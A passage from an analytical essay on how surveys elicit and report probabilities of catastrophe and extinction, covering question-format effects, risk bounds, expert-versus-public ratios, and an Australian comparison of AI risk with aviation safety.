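A less precise statement can be just as useful. If a regulator will act on any risk above 1%, reporting that every method gave an estimate above 1% supports that decision as well as reporting 4% does, and is easier to defend.

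### The public's two estimates of extinction

The public's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% when given as a percentage and 1 in 15 million in the other format. These differ by a factor of 750,000, far outside any reasonable margin, so the procedure rules out a single figure.

A range of "1 in 15 million to 5%" would record the answers accurately, but it would be too wide to use. At today's population, it spans about 550 to more than 400 million expected deaths.

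The lowest answer obtained is not necessarily a lower bound, so we can't conclude that the risk is at least 1 in 15 million just because the lower method gave that figure. In Fischhoff and MacGregor's study of diseases, the lowest estimate of the death rate from influenza across four question formats was 6 deaths per 100,000 cases, but the actual rate was 1. The highest answer isn't necessarily an upper bound either. For cancer, all four formats gave estimates below 22,000 deaths per 100,000 cases, but the actual rate was 37,500.

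A third method might also have given an even lower answer. Some respondents seem to choose the lowest number among the examples, so adding a 1-in-a-billion example might well have lowered the median further. Even in the format that gave a median of 1 in 15 million, up to half of the respondents gave lower answers.

The case for treating 5% as an upper bound is better, but still too weak. Asking for percentages probably inflates estimates of very small risks, but this bias is not well enough established for extinction to support a bound on the risk itself. Experts in the 2022 tournament put extinction from any cause at 6%, as 80,000 Hours reports, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Their estimates may be inflated too, because both groups answered in percentages, but a publisher would need some evidence before telling readers that the risk is lower than the experts think.

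A ranking doesn't help much either, because both formats put extinction from any cause above extinction from AI, which is true by definition. AI's share of the total is more informative, because it was similar in both formats (40% and 50%). So the survey gives some support for saying that the public considers AI a large part of extinction risk, but it doesn't show how high the public thinks the total risk is.

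The publisher should report the disagreement between the two methods: "The median answer was 5% when we asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when we asked for '1 in X' after showing examples of rare events. We don't know which is closer to what people believe."

### What a bound can and cannot show

Physicists had to justify a bound in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that similar collisions had already happened in nature. One group based its bound on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of high-energy cosmic rays, and the other used the observed rate of exploding stars.

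The group that used exploding stars put the chance of a catastrophe over ten years of operation below 1 in 50 million. It called this result "safe and stringent" and inferred that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this doesn't follow. If the risk per decade were exactly at the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million decades would be 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

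Kent's main argument is about the difference between a bound and an estimate. The Moon's survival puts an upper bound on the risk but doesn't show how far below it the risk is, and Kent accepts that the risk is zero if current physics is right. But if the bound is supposed to reassure people on its own, they should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With a population of six billion, a risk of 1 in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

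The group that used the Moon had written that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, it removed such remarks, refined its most cautious bound to 1 in 100,000 and declined to judge what level of risk was acceptable. It also put more emphasis on the theoretical arguments that strangelets of this kind don't exist. Kent was troubled that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised paper.

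Even these bounds were less firm than they looked. They corresponded to a risk at which the Moon would have met an average of one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. At that average, the chance of meeting none is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an average of about three, since e⁻³ is about 0.05, and would make each bound about three times higher.

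The same reasoning gives almost no reassurance about AI. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe from widely used chatbots has been constant at r. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then (1 − r)⁴, which falls to 5% when r is 53%. With 95% confidence, the safe record rules out only yearly risks above 53%, and it rules out even less if future systems are more dangerous.

Some critics object that Kent's approach counts the possible harms of an experiment and ignores the benefits. Kent agrees that benefits may justify a risk, but replies that they can't make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed it was negligible. He recommends that society agree on acceptable bounds before anyone needs them, and that experts with no stake in a project help assess its risks. He uses British limits on radiation hazards to arrive at a maximum of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for an event that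 kills everyone. Others might choose a very different limit, but without one set in advance, almost any small number can look reassuring.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small estimates have a further weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

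P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. So if the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would most likely have been flawed.

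A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and authors don't retract every flawed paper. The analysis that used exploding stars had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

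The collider argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the machine had been running for five years. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people would find themselves on a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but the episode showed that experts can miss a gap in an argument this important. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of the later Large Hadron Collider has spoken of a risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

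The best remedy is to have independent arguments. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had roughly this structure. Any black holes it produced should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have revealed any danger. If they kept no charge either, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed old, dense stars. However, Kent notes in his discussion of the earlier collider that the different arguments relied on some of the same physics. Shared assumptions weaken such a case, just as shared errors make agreement between surveys weaker evidence.

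Suppose someone has a careful argument that the risk of human extinction is 1 in 15 million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error therefore limits how small a risk anyone can confidently claim. The same calculation barely changes a larger estimate, lowering 5% to 4.96%.

This does not make 1 in 10,000 a lower bound on the risk. The calculation depends on the risk if the argument is wrong, which someone has to estimate. If that risk is one in a million instead of 1%, the total is about 1 in 13 million, barely different from the original figure. Ord and colleagues concede that, for the collider, few people would claim to know what value to use. Their formula shows what someone who claims a tiny risk needs to justify, but the justification still depends on judgement.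 The formula also can't correct a survey of opinion, because people may sincerely believe that the risk is 1 in 15 million even if they shouldn't.

### A share reported as a probability

A publisher can also get a usable answer and then report it as the answer to a different question. This happened in November 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The first version of the report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. As titotal explains, three different quantities had become confused:

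- the probability that progress will be rapid, which the main text appeared to report
- the probability that panellists will choose "rapid" as the best description, which a footnote described
- the percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid", which the survey had actually asked for.

Here is an example adapted from titotal's. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

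0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the best answer under the panel's scoring, which penalises squared errors. If it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, even with the same beliefs. A forecaster with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a probability of only about 4%.

In election forecasts, a candidate's predicted share of votes can be far from their probability of winning. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) calculates that a candidate with a forecast share of 52% and a standard error of two points has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* reports that forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning from projected electoral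 college shares of 56% to 60%.

After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report's wording to match the question. But correcting the wording can't establish which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what was being asked, and one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

Karger and his co-authors defended the question itself. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger added that the panel is more trustworthy than any one member. A stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happens, and asking how the others will vote separates that expert's quirks from the group's judgement. He also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report, because each of its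 five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands and that questions with checkable answers are valuable. But a forecaster who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might think that rapid progress has a 50% chance, or might think that panellists will vote at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then separately how the panel is likely to vote. The direct question would show what experts believe, and the institute could score the other. It would also have given the authors a second number to compare with the 23%, which might have exposed the error before publication.

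Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors for a "traceable account" of how they reached each finding. For a survey, that account should include the exact question next to the number. A reader who saw "what percent of panelists" beside "a 23% chance" could have noticed the mismatch.

### Publishing a single figure anyway

Some researchers would publish a single figure even when they doubt its accuracy. Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low. He still thinks publishing them is important. People who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Published probabilities give them a common starting point, so a critic can say "I am much less concerned than these experts" and explain why.

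Karger compares this with surveys of expected inflation and economic growth, which researchers have run since the 1960s. Repeated surveys can be useful even if their estimates are too high or too low. If a method always overstates the risk by a factor of 100, a rise from 2% to 4% still shows that estimates have doubled. This works only if the method and its bias stay the same. Researchers can also soon measure the errors in inflation surveys by comparing them with actual inflation, which they can't do with extinction surveys.

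*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that when people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. It cites the engineers who warned of the danger before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, without large statistical trials to support them. It also considers the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could be used to prohibit almost anything, and replies that the claimed risks from AI are "very far from tiny". That is true of the percentages experts have given but not of the public's 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, so the reply depends on the elicitation method.

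The main argument against a single figure, made by Valentine, is that readers give it the authority of better-founded numbers such as rain forecasts. A survey makes this problem worse in one way, because readers may take its careful procedure, including its sample sizes and confidence intervals, as evidence for the estimate.

Valentine considers several ways to reduce the misunderstanding. A speaker can explain that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, then give a number "if forced". This is honest, but people who quote the number tend to leave out the explanation. The phrase "a small but serious chance" is harder to misquote but gives no figure. Quoting a survey median with its error bars is accurate, but it doesn't tell the audience what the speaker thinks, and the error bars don't account for the effect of the question format.

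Shared reference points and accountability are reasons to publish the results, but not to choose one of them as the headline. Critics can disagree with two figures as easily as with one, and researchers can track both over time. A publisher whose methods give different figures could put both in the same sentence, as in "5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how we asked". Someone could still quote only one figure, but they would have to cut the sentence to do so.

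## Comparing expert and public estimates as ratios

A publisher who can't defend either the expert or the public estimate may still be able to report the ratio between them. If a response format makes everyone's answers ten times too high, dividing the experts' figure by the public's removes the error. Ratios also make good headlines. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that expert estimates put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above that of commercial aviation, whose safety standards 94% of surveyed Australians expect AI to meet.

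That ratio compares what experts believe with what the public wants, so it doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about the size of the risk. Three kinds of ratio are easy to confuse:

| Ratio | What it divides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert to public | Experts' estimate of an event by the public's estimate of the same event | 62% / 35% = 1.8 |
| Estimated to tolerated | The risk people think exists by the risk people say they would accept | "4,000 times" |
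| AI's share | The risk from AI by the risk from all causes | 10% / 15% = 67% |

One of these ratios can be large while the others are small. For example, experts and the public could give the same estimate for a risk that both find intolerable, and AI could account for nine-tenths of a total risk that is too small to worry about.

### Experts and the public on the same event

In its standing panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public the same question about a major AI harm event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage). The medians were 62% and 35%. The risk ratio is

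0.62 / 0.35 = 1.8,

and the odds ratio is

(0.62 / 0.38) / (0.35 / 0.65) = 1.63 / 0.54 = 3.0.

Both ratios are correct, but a journalist who reads "three times the odds" may well write "three times as likely", which is wrong here. The risk ratio is easier to explain, but it can't get very high when probabilities are large. Even a group that was certain of the event would give a probability only 2.9 times the public's 35%. The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the publisher counts, while the odds ratio is 3.0 either way. Experts' probability of the event is 1.8 times the public's, but the public's probability of a future without it is 1.7 times the experts' (65% against 38%).

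For superforecasters, whose median was 70%, the risk ratio to the public is 2.0 and the odds ratio is 4.3. The choice between the two ratios hardly matters when the probabilities are small. For example, estimates of 2% and 1% give a risk ratio of 2.00 and an odds ratio of 2.02.

A percentage from an opinion poll often can't be used in such a ratio. According to the polling company Roy Morgan, 25% of Australians say that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. That 25% is a share of people, and it could include both someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 60%, so dividing an expert's 3% estimate by it would be meaningless.

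### The same ratio in two formats

The harm event suits this comparison because everyone answered the same question in the same format. The comparison is much weaker for extinction by 2100, because the 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters answered only in percentages, while the public's answers have one median in percentages and another in the "1 in X" format.

| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Divided by the public's 5% | Divided by the public's 1 in 15 million |
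|---|---|---|
| Experts (6%) | 1.2 | 900,000 |
| Superforecasters (1%) | 0.2 | 150,000 |

For superforecasters even the direction changes. They are either five times less worried than the public or 150,000 times more worried.

The reason is easiest to see in logarithms. Let e and p be the logarithms of what experts and the public believe, and let b_E and b_P be the amounts by which the elicitation method shifts each group's answers. The logarithm of the published ratio is then

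(e − p) + (b_E − b_P).

Bias cancels out of the ratio only if it is equal for experts and the public (b_E = b_P). This requires that both groups answer the same question in the same format, and that the format affects them equally. The figure of 900,000 does not meet the first requirement, because it divides a percentage by a "1 in X" answer.

Nobody seems to have given the experts the second format, so the ratio it would produce is unknown. It depends on how far their 6% would fall:

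| Fall in the experts' figure | Experts' new figure | New ratio to the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 900,000 |
| By a factor of 10,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 90 |
| By a factor of 750,000, like the public's | 1 in 12.5 million | 1.2 |

The middle row uses the drop in expert estimates that one commenter on the tournament imagined. In that case, a publisher who matched the formats would still have two ratios, 1.2 and 90, and could not tell from them which was closer to the real difference in belief. The format could plausibly affect experts and the public unequally, because most of the experts had formed views on these risks beforehand.

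A researcher can test for this by randomly assigning people within each group to one of two formats and calculating the expert-to-public ratio for each format. Dividing one ratio by the other shows how much the comparison depends on the format. If the interval for that quotient lies inside the equivalence margin, the researcher can publish the expert-to-public ratio even when neither group's probability is publishable.

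The tournament comparison has other weaknesses that using the same format for both groups wouldn't fix. The experts had debated each other for months, while the public respondents only filled in a survey. Those respondents were also college graduates rather than a sample of the general public.

### An interval for the ratio

Experts and members of the public are different people, so the interval for the ratio of their geometric means uses the standard error for separate groups. Suppose 100 experts have a geometric mean of 2% and 900 members of the public have one of 1%, and the standard deviations of their log answers are 1 and 1.5. The ratio is 2, and the calculation is

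0.301 ± 1.96 × √(1²/100 + 1.5²/900) = 0.082 to 0.520,

which as a ratio is 1.2 to 3.3. The experts in this made-up case do give higher answers, but whether they are 20% higher or three times higher is unclear. Recruiting more of the public wouldn't settle it. With an unlimited public sample the interval would still run from 1.3 to 3.1, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 experts.

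Researchers should bootstrap the interval around a ratio of medians. The risk ratio formula in epidemiology textbooks is for counts, such as when 62 of 100 people in one group and 35 of 100 in another fall ill. The panel's 62% is a median of beliefs, so its uncertainty depends on how widely those beliefs spread, which the textbook formula does not account for.

It may also help to report how often a randomly chosen expert gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the public. If that happens 52% of the time, the groups largely overlap, whatever the ratio of their medians. This measure uses only the order of the answers, so it works even when some answers are zero.

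### AI's share of total risk

AI's share of total risk is a ratio that can be calculated for each respondent, because the same person estimates both numbers. In the standing panel's rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Dividing the medians gives 67%. The Forecasting Research Institute instead calculated each respondent's share and took the median, which was also 67%.

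The two calculations needn't agree. Here are three imaginary experts whose median answers are the same as the panel's:

| Expert | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 91% |
| C | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The ratio of the medians is still 67%, although the typical expert attributes only 30% of the risk to AI, because the 10% and the 15% come from different people, B and C. A publisher needs the individual answers to claim that "the median expert attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI", since that is a claim about individual shares. Individual ratios can't be calculated between experts and the public because nobody belongs to both groups, and the ratio of medians is usually the figure available.

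With slow AI progress, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 2%, and the median share of total catastrophe risk attributed to AI was roughly 30%. Together these suggest a total risk of about 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% total also leaves 5%. This arithmetic is rough because it uses medians and ignores the chance of two catastrophes in one century, but it suggests that most experts expect fast AI progress to add a new danger without making existing ones much worse.

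AI's share of the total risk seems to depend less on the question format than the other ratios do. For extinction, the public's answers in the two formats implied similar shares, 40% and 50%. The superforecasters' medians, 0.38% for AI and 1% for any cause, give 38%. The share is probably more stable because each person answers both the AI question and the any-cause question in the same format, so most of the format's effect cancels.

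Some of this stability may be artificial. A person who picks the lowest number on a list of examples for AI risk, and a number close to it for total risk, will produce a plausible-looking share without having thought about either. The share also doesn't show how large the risk is, because AI could account for 67% of a 15% risk or of a 15-in-a-million risk. Publishers should also avoid calculating a share from different groups' estimates. The tournament's 3% for AI extinction came from its AI experts and its 6% for extinction from any cause came from all its experts, so dividing one by the other gives a share of 50% that isn't any group's estimate.

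### Expert and lay ideas of risk

Experts and the public may also give different answers because they mean different things by "risk". In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of 15 experts ranked it twentieth.

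The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths closely. The lay groups' rankings did so less, and ignorance doesn't fully explain the difference. When asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all. They rated it risky because they dreaded it, found it unfamiliar and thought a bad year could be disastrous. Answers to "how risky is AI?" may likewise reflect dread, which can't be divided by an expert's probability.

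Later researchers doubted that experts and the public differ as much as this suggests. Lennart Sjöberg objected that Slovic's expert group was tiny and that most of its members didn't specialise in the hazards they ranked. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine comparisons in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately than the public. Experts in such studies also tend to differ from the public in age, sex and education, any of which could explain a gap in the answers.

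*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. The ratings used six-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
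|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, all statements | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to oneself, all statements | 19 | 35 |
| Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| Likelihood that humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 |

The experts expected more from AI in general than the public did, but considered it less dangerous and far less likely to destroy humanity. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, but a 56-point gap is still about four times the standard error if ratings of the statement about destroying humanity varied as much as ratings overall.

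On the harm event in the standing panel, the public gave the lower estimate. The two results may be consistent. Brauner and colleagues found that the public's average ratings covered a narrower range than the experts', although the two correlated at 0.73 across the 71 statements. Part of the difference in range comes from the small number of experts who rated each statement, since averages of fewer answers vary more. If the public gives middling answers to most questions, experts will give higher estimates than the public for likely events, such as an accident that kills 50 people, and lower estimates for unlikely ones. There would then be no single expert-to-public ratio for AI risk, and a publisher would have to report a separate ratio for each event.

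The ratings can't be turned into a ratio. On the original six-point scale, −76 corresponds to an average rating of 1.6 and −20 to an average of 3.0. The lowest point is labeled "will not happen", and a respondent might choose it for a probability of zero, one in a million or 5%.

People's general like or dislike of AI could also bias the two groups by different amounts. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. This matters most for questions that use the word "risk". Surveys that ask for a probability may be less affected, because likelihood ratings were only weakly correlated with perceived risk (0.21 for the public and 0.14 for experts).

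The study has the usual recruitment problems. Brauner and colleagues recruited their experts through academic contacts, conference lists and forwarded invitations, and 11 of the 119 experts reported only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English, while the public answered in German.

### The Australian comparison with aviation

Tolerated risk is harder to measure than estimated risk because it is a preference. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as the level of exposure that a society or individual is willing to withstand. They trace the practice of setting thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems and point out that governments have not agreed on one for AI. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts how to set one, with options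 including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, people's preferences and the thresholds of other industries. Most experts wanted thresholds to be justified, but they reached no consensus on how.

The Australian comparison used a benchmark based on people's preferences and another industry's record. Of the survey's 933 respondents, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts those standards at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that experts' assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher, and that AI experts put the risk 30,000 times higher. His article likens this to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the numbers and refers readers to a technical report dated 26 November 2025. Neither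 article shows the calculation.

The following is a reconstruction, and the technical report may have taken different steps. Noetel gives the forecasters' range for catastrophic risk by 2100 as 2% to 12%. This matches the 2022 tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe, which were 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Their medians for AI extinction were 0.38% and 3%. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people, that any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million (the tournament's minimum), and that the deaths are spread over 75 years.

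| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser catastrophe | 1.72% × 800 million = 13.8 million | 9% × 800 million = 72 million |
| Extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44.2 million | 312 million |
| Per year | 589,000 | 4.16 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths | 3,900 | 27,700 |

Using the full 2.1% and 12% for the first row counts extinction twice and gives 4,200 and 29,900. Either version nearly reproduces the published numbers. The Dreamliner comparison is also consistent, since five crashes a day, each with 330 people on board, would kill about 600,000 people a year.

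If this is how the survey team got its figures, the arithmetic is reasonable, but several choices behind it are open to dispute. Multiplying medians doesn't give the group's average expected deaths. Using means would probably give a higher figure and widen the gap. The article also describes the 4,000-fold figure as a risk that Australians "currently face", although the forecasts run to 2100 and many forecasters expect most of the danger to come later. But the standing panel's shorter forecasts give similar results. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected deaths, averaged over four and a half years, are about 950 and 12,000 times aviation's annual toll.

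The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. A 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight comes to 150 deaths a year because people take about 4.5 billion flights a year. A respondent who wants AI to be as safe as flying might be thinking of the risk each time they use it. If a billion people use AI once a day, the same risk per use comes to about 12,000 deaths a year, 81 times aviation's total. By that standard, the superforecasters' estimate is 48 times what people tolerate, instead of 3,900 times. But passengers choose to fly, and an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI, so respondents might want a stricter standard for AI than for flying.

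The response format affects these ratios most. When the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, the answer was 2%, which by the same method is 14,000 times aviation's toll. In the other format, it was 1 in 30 million, or fewer than four expected deaths a year, which would make AI about 40 times safer than aviation. The commenter on the tournament imagined a second format lowering the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the AI experts' by 10,000. Their ratios would then shrink from 3,900 and 27,700 to about 4 and 3.

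The comparison also sets a count of deaths beside a kind of risk whose probability nobody can specify the way an insurer would. A May text from the Australian Treasury (2026) warns of this limit.

A mismatched target event could distort the comparison further. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) compares the Delphi study's results with the risks that people tolerate from aviation and nuclear power. The Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe was far below the tournament's, and financial losses alone could meet it. If each catastrophe killed a million people, the experts' 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities over five years would imply about 290 times as many expected deaths as aviation causes. The ratio would be about 230,000 with the tournament's 800 million deaths, and a purely financial catastrophe would involve no deaths to compare.

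### Two answers about tolerance

The same Australian survey provides a second measure of tolerated risk. It offered respondents a trade in which AI would solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years but carry a risk of catastrophe. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk.

Parity with aviation is a far stricter standard. At 150 deaths a year, aviation kills 11,250 people in 75 years. An extinction risk with the same expected deaths would be

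11,250 / 8 billion ≈ 1 in 700,000.

A 1% risk of catastrophe is about 7,000 times the risk that would match aviation's standard, which is about 1 in 700,000 if "catastrophe" means the death of everyone. If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, the matching risk is about 1 in 70,000 and the gap is 700-fold. If 94% of respondents want aviation's standard and 50% would accept a 1% risk, at least 44% gave both answers, assuming that everyone answered both questions.

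These people's answers may be consistent. The aviation question asks for a standard without mentioning any drawback to a strict one, so there is little reason to choose a lower one, while the trade-off question offers enormous benefits. Someone could sincerely want AI to be as safe as flying and still accept more danger in return for 20 extra years of life. The gap therefore reflects both a real difference between the two situations and any effect of the wording. No single number can be called "the risk that Australians will tolerate".

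In a third survey question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. The answers show how long a delay people would accept to reduce the risk, but not that they would be content with the remaining 0.5%. As a risk of extinction, 0.5% is still about 3,600 times aviation parity.

Respondents may also have paid little attention to the percentages. Perhaps half would have refused a 0.001% risk too, because they object to gambling with catastrophe at any odds. A researcher could test this by asking different groups about risks of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. If about half of each group refuses, respondents are objecting on principle, and their answers don't provide a tolerated risk level to divide by. The format of the question probably also affects the answers, since "1%" sounds smaller than "eighty million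 deaths on average".

### Wording the results

For the harm event, a publisher can give both figures and the ratio: "Experts put the chance at 62% and the public at 35%, so the experts' figure is 1.8 times as high." The two percentages should stay in the sentence, because readers can't recover them from the ratio.

For extinction, the evidence supports a narrower statement, such as "Experts and the public gave similar answers as percentages, 6% and 5% respectively. In another format, the public's answer was 1 in 15 million, and nobody has asked experts in that format." The ratio of 900,000 shouldn't be used to measure how much more worried experts are.

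The Australian results are best reported separately. Most respondents said they want AI to be at least as safe as flying, and half would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk even for very large benefits. Both findings support the claim that many Australians want low risk from AI. A publisher who also wants the comparison with aviation could write, "If the forecasters' percentages are right, AI's expected deaths are thousands of times those of commercial aviation." The "if" clause is necessary, and the sentence doesn't describe how much risk people would tolerate.
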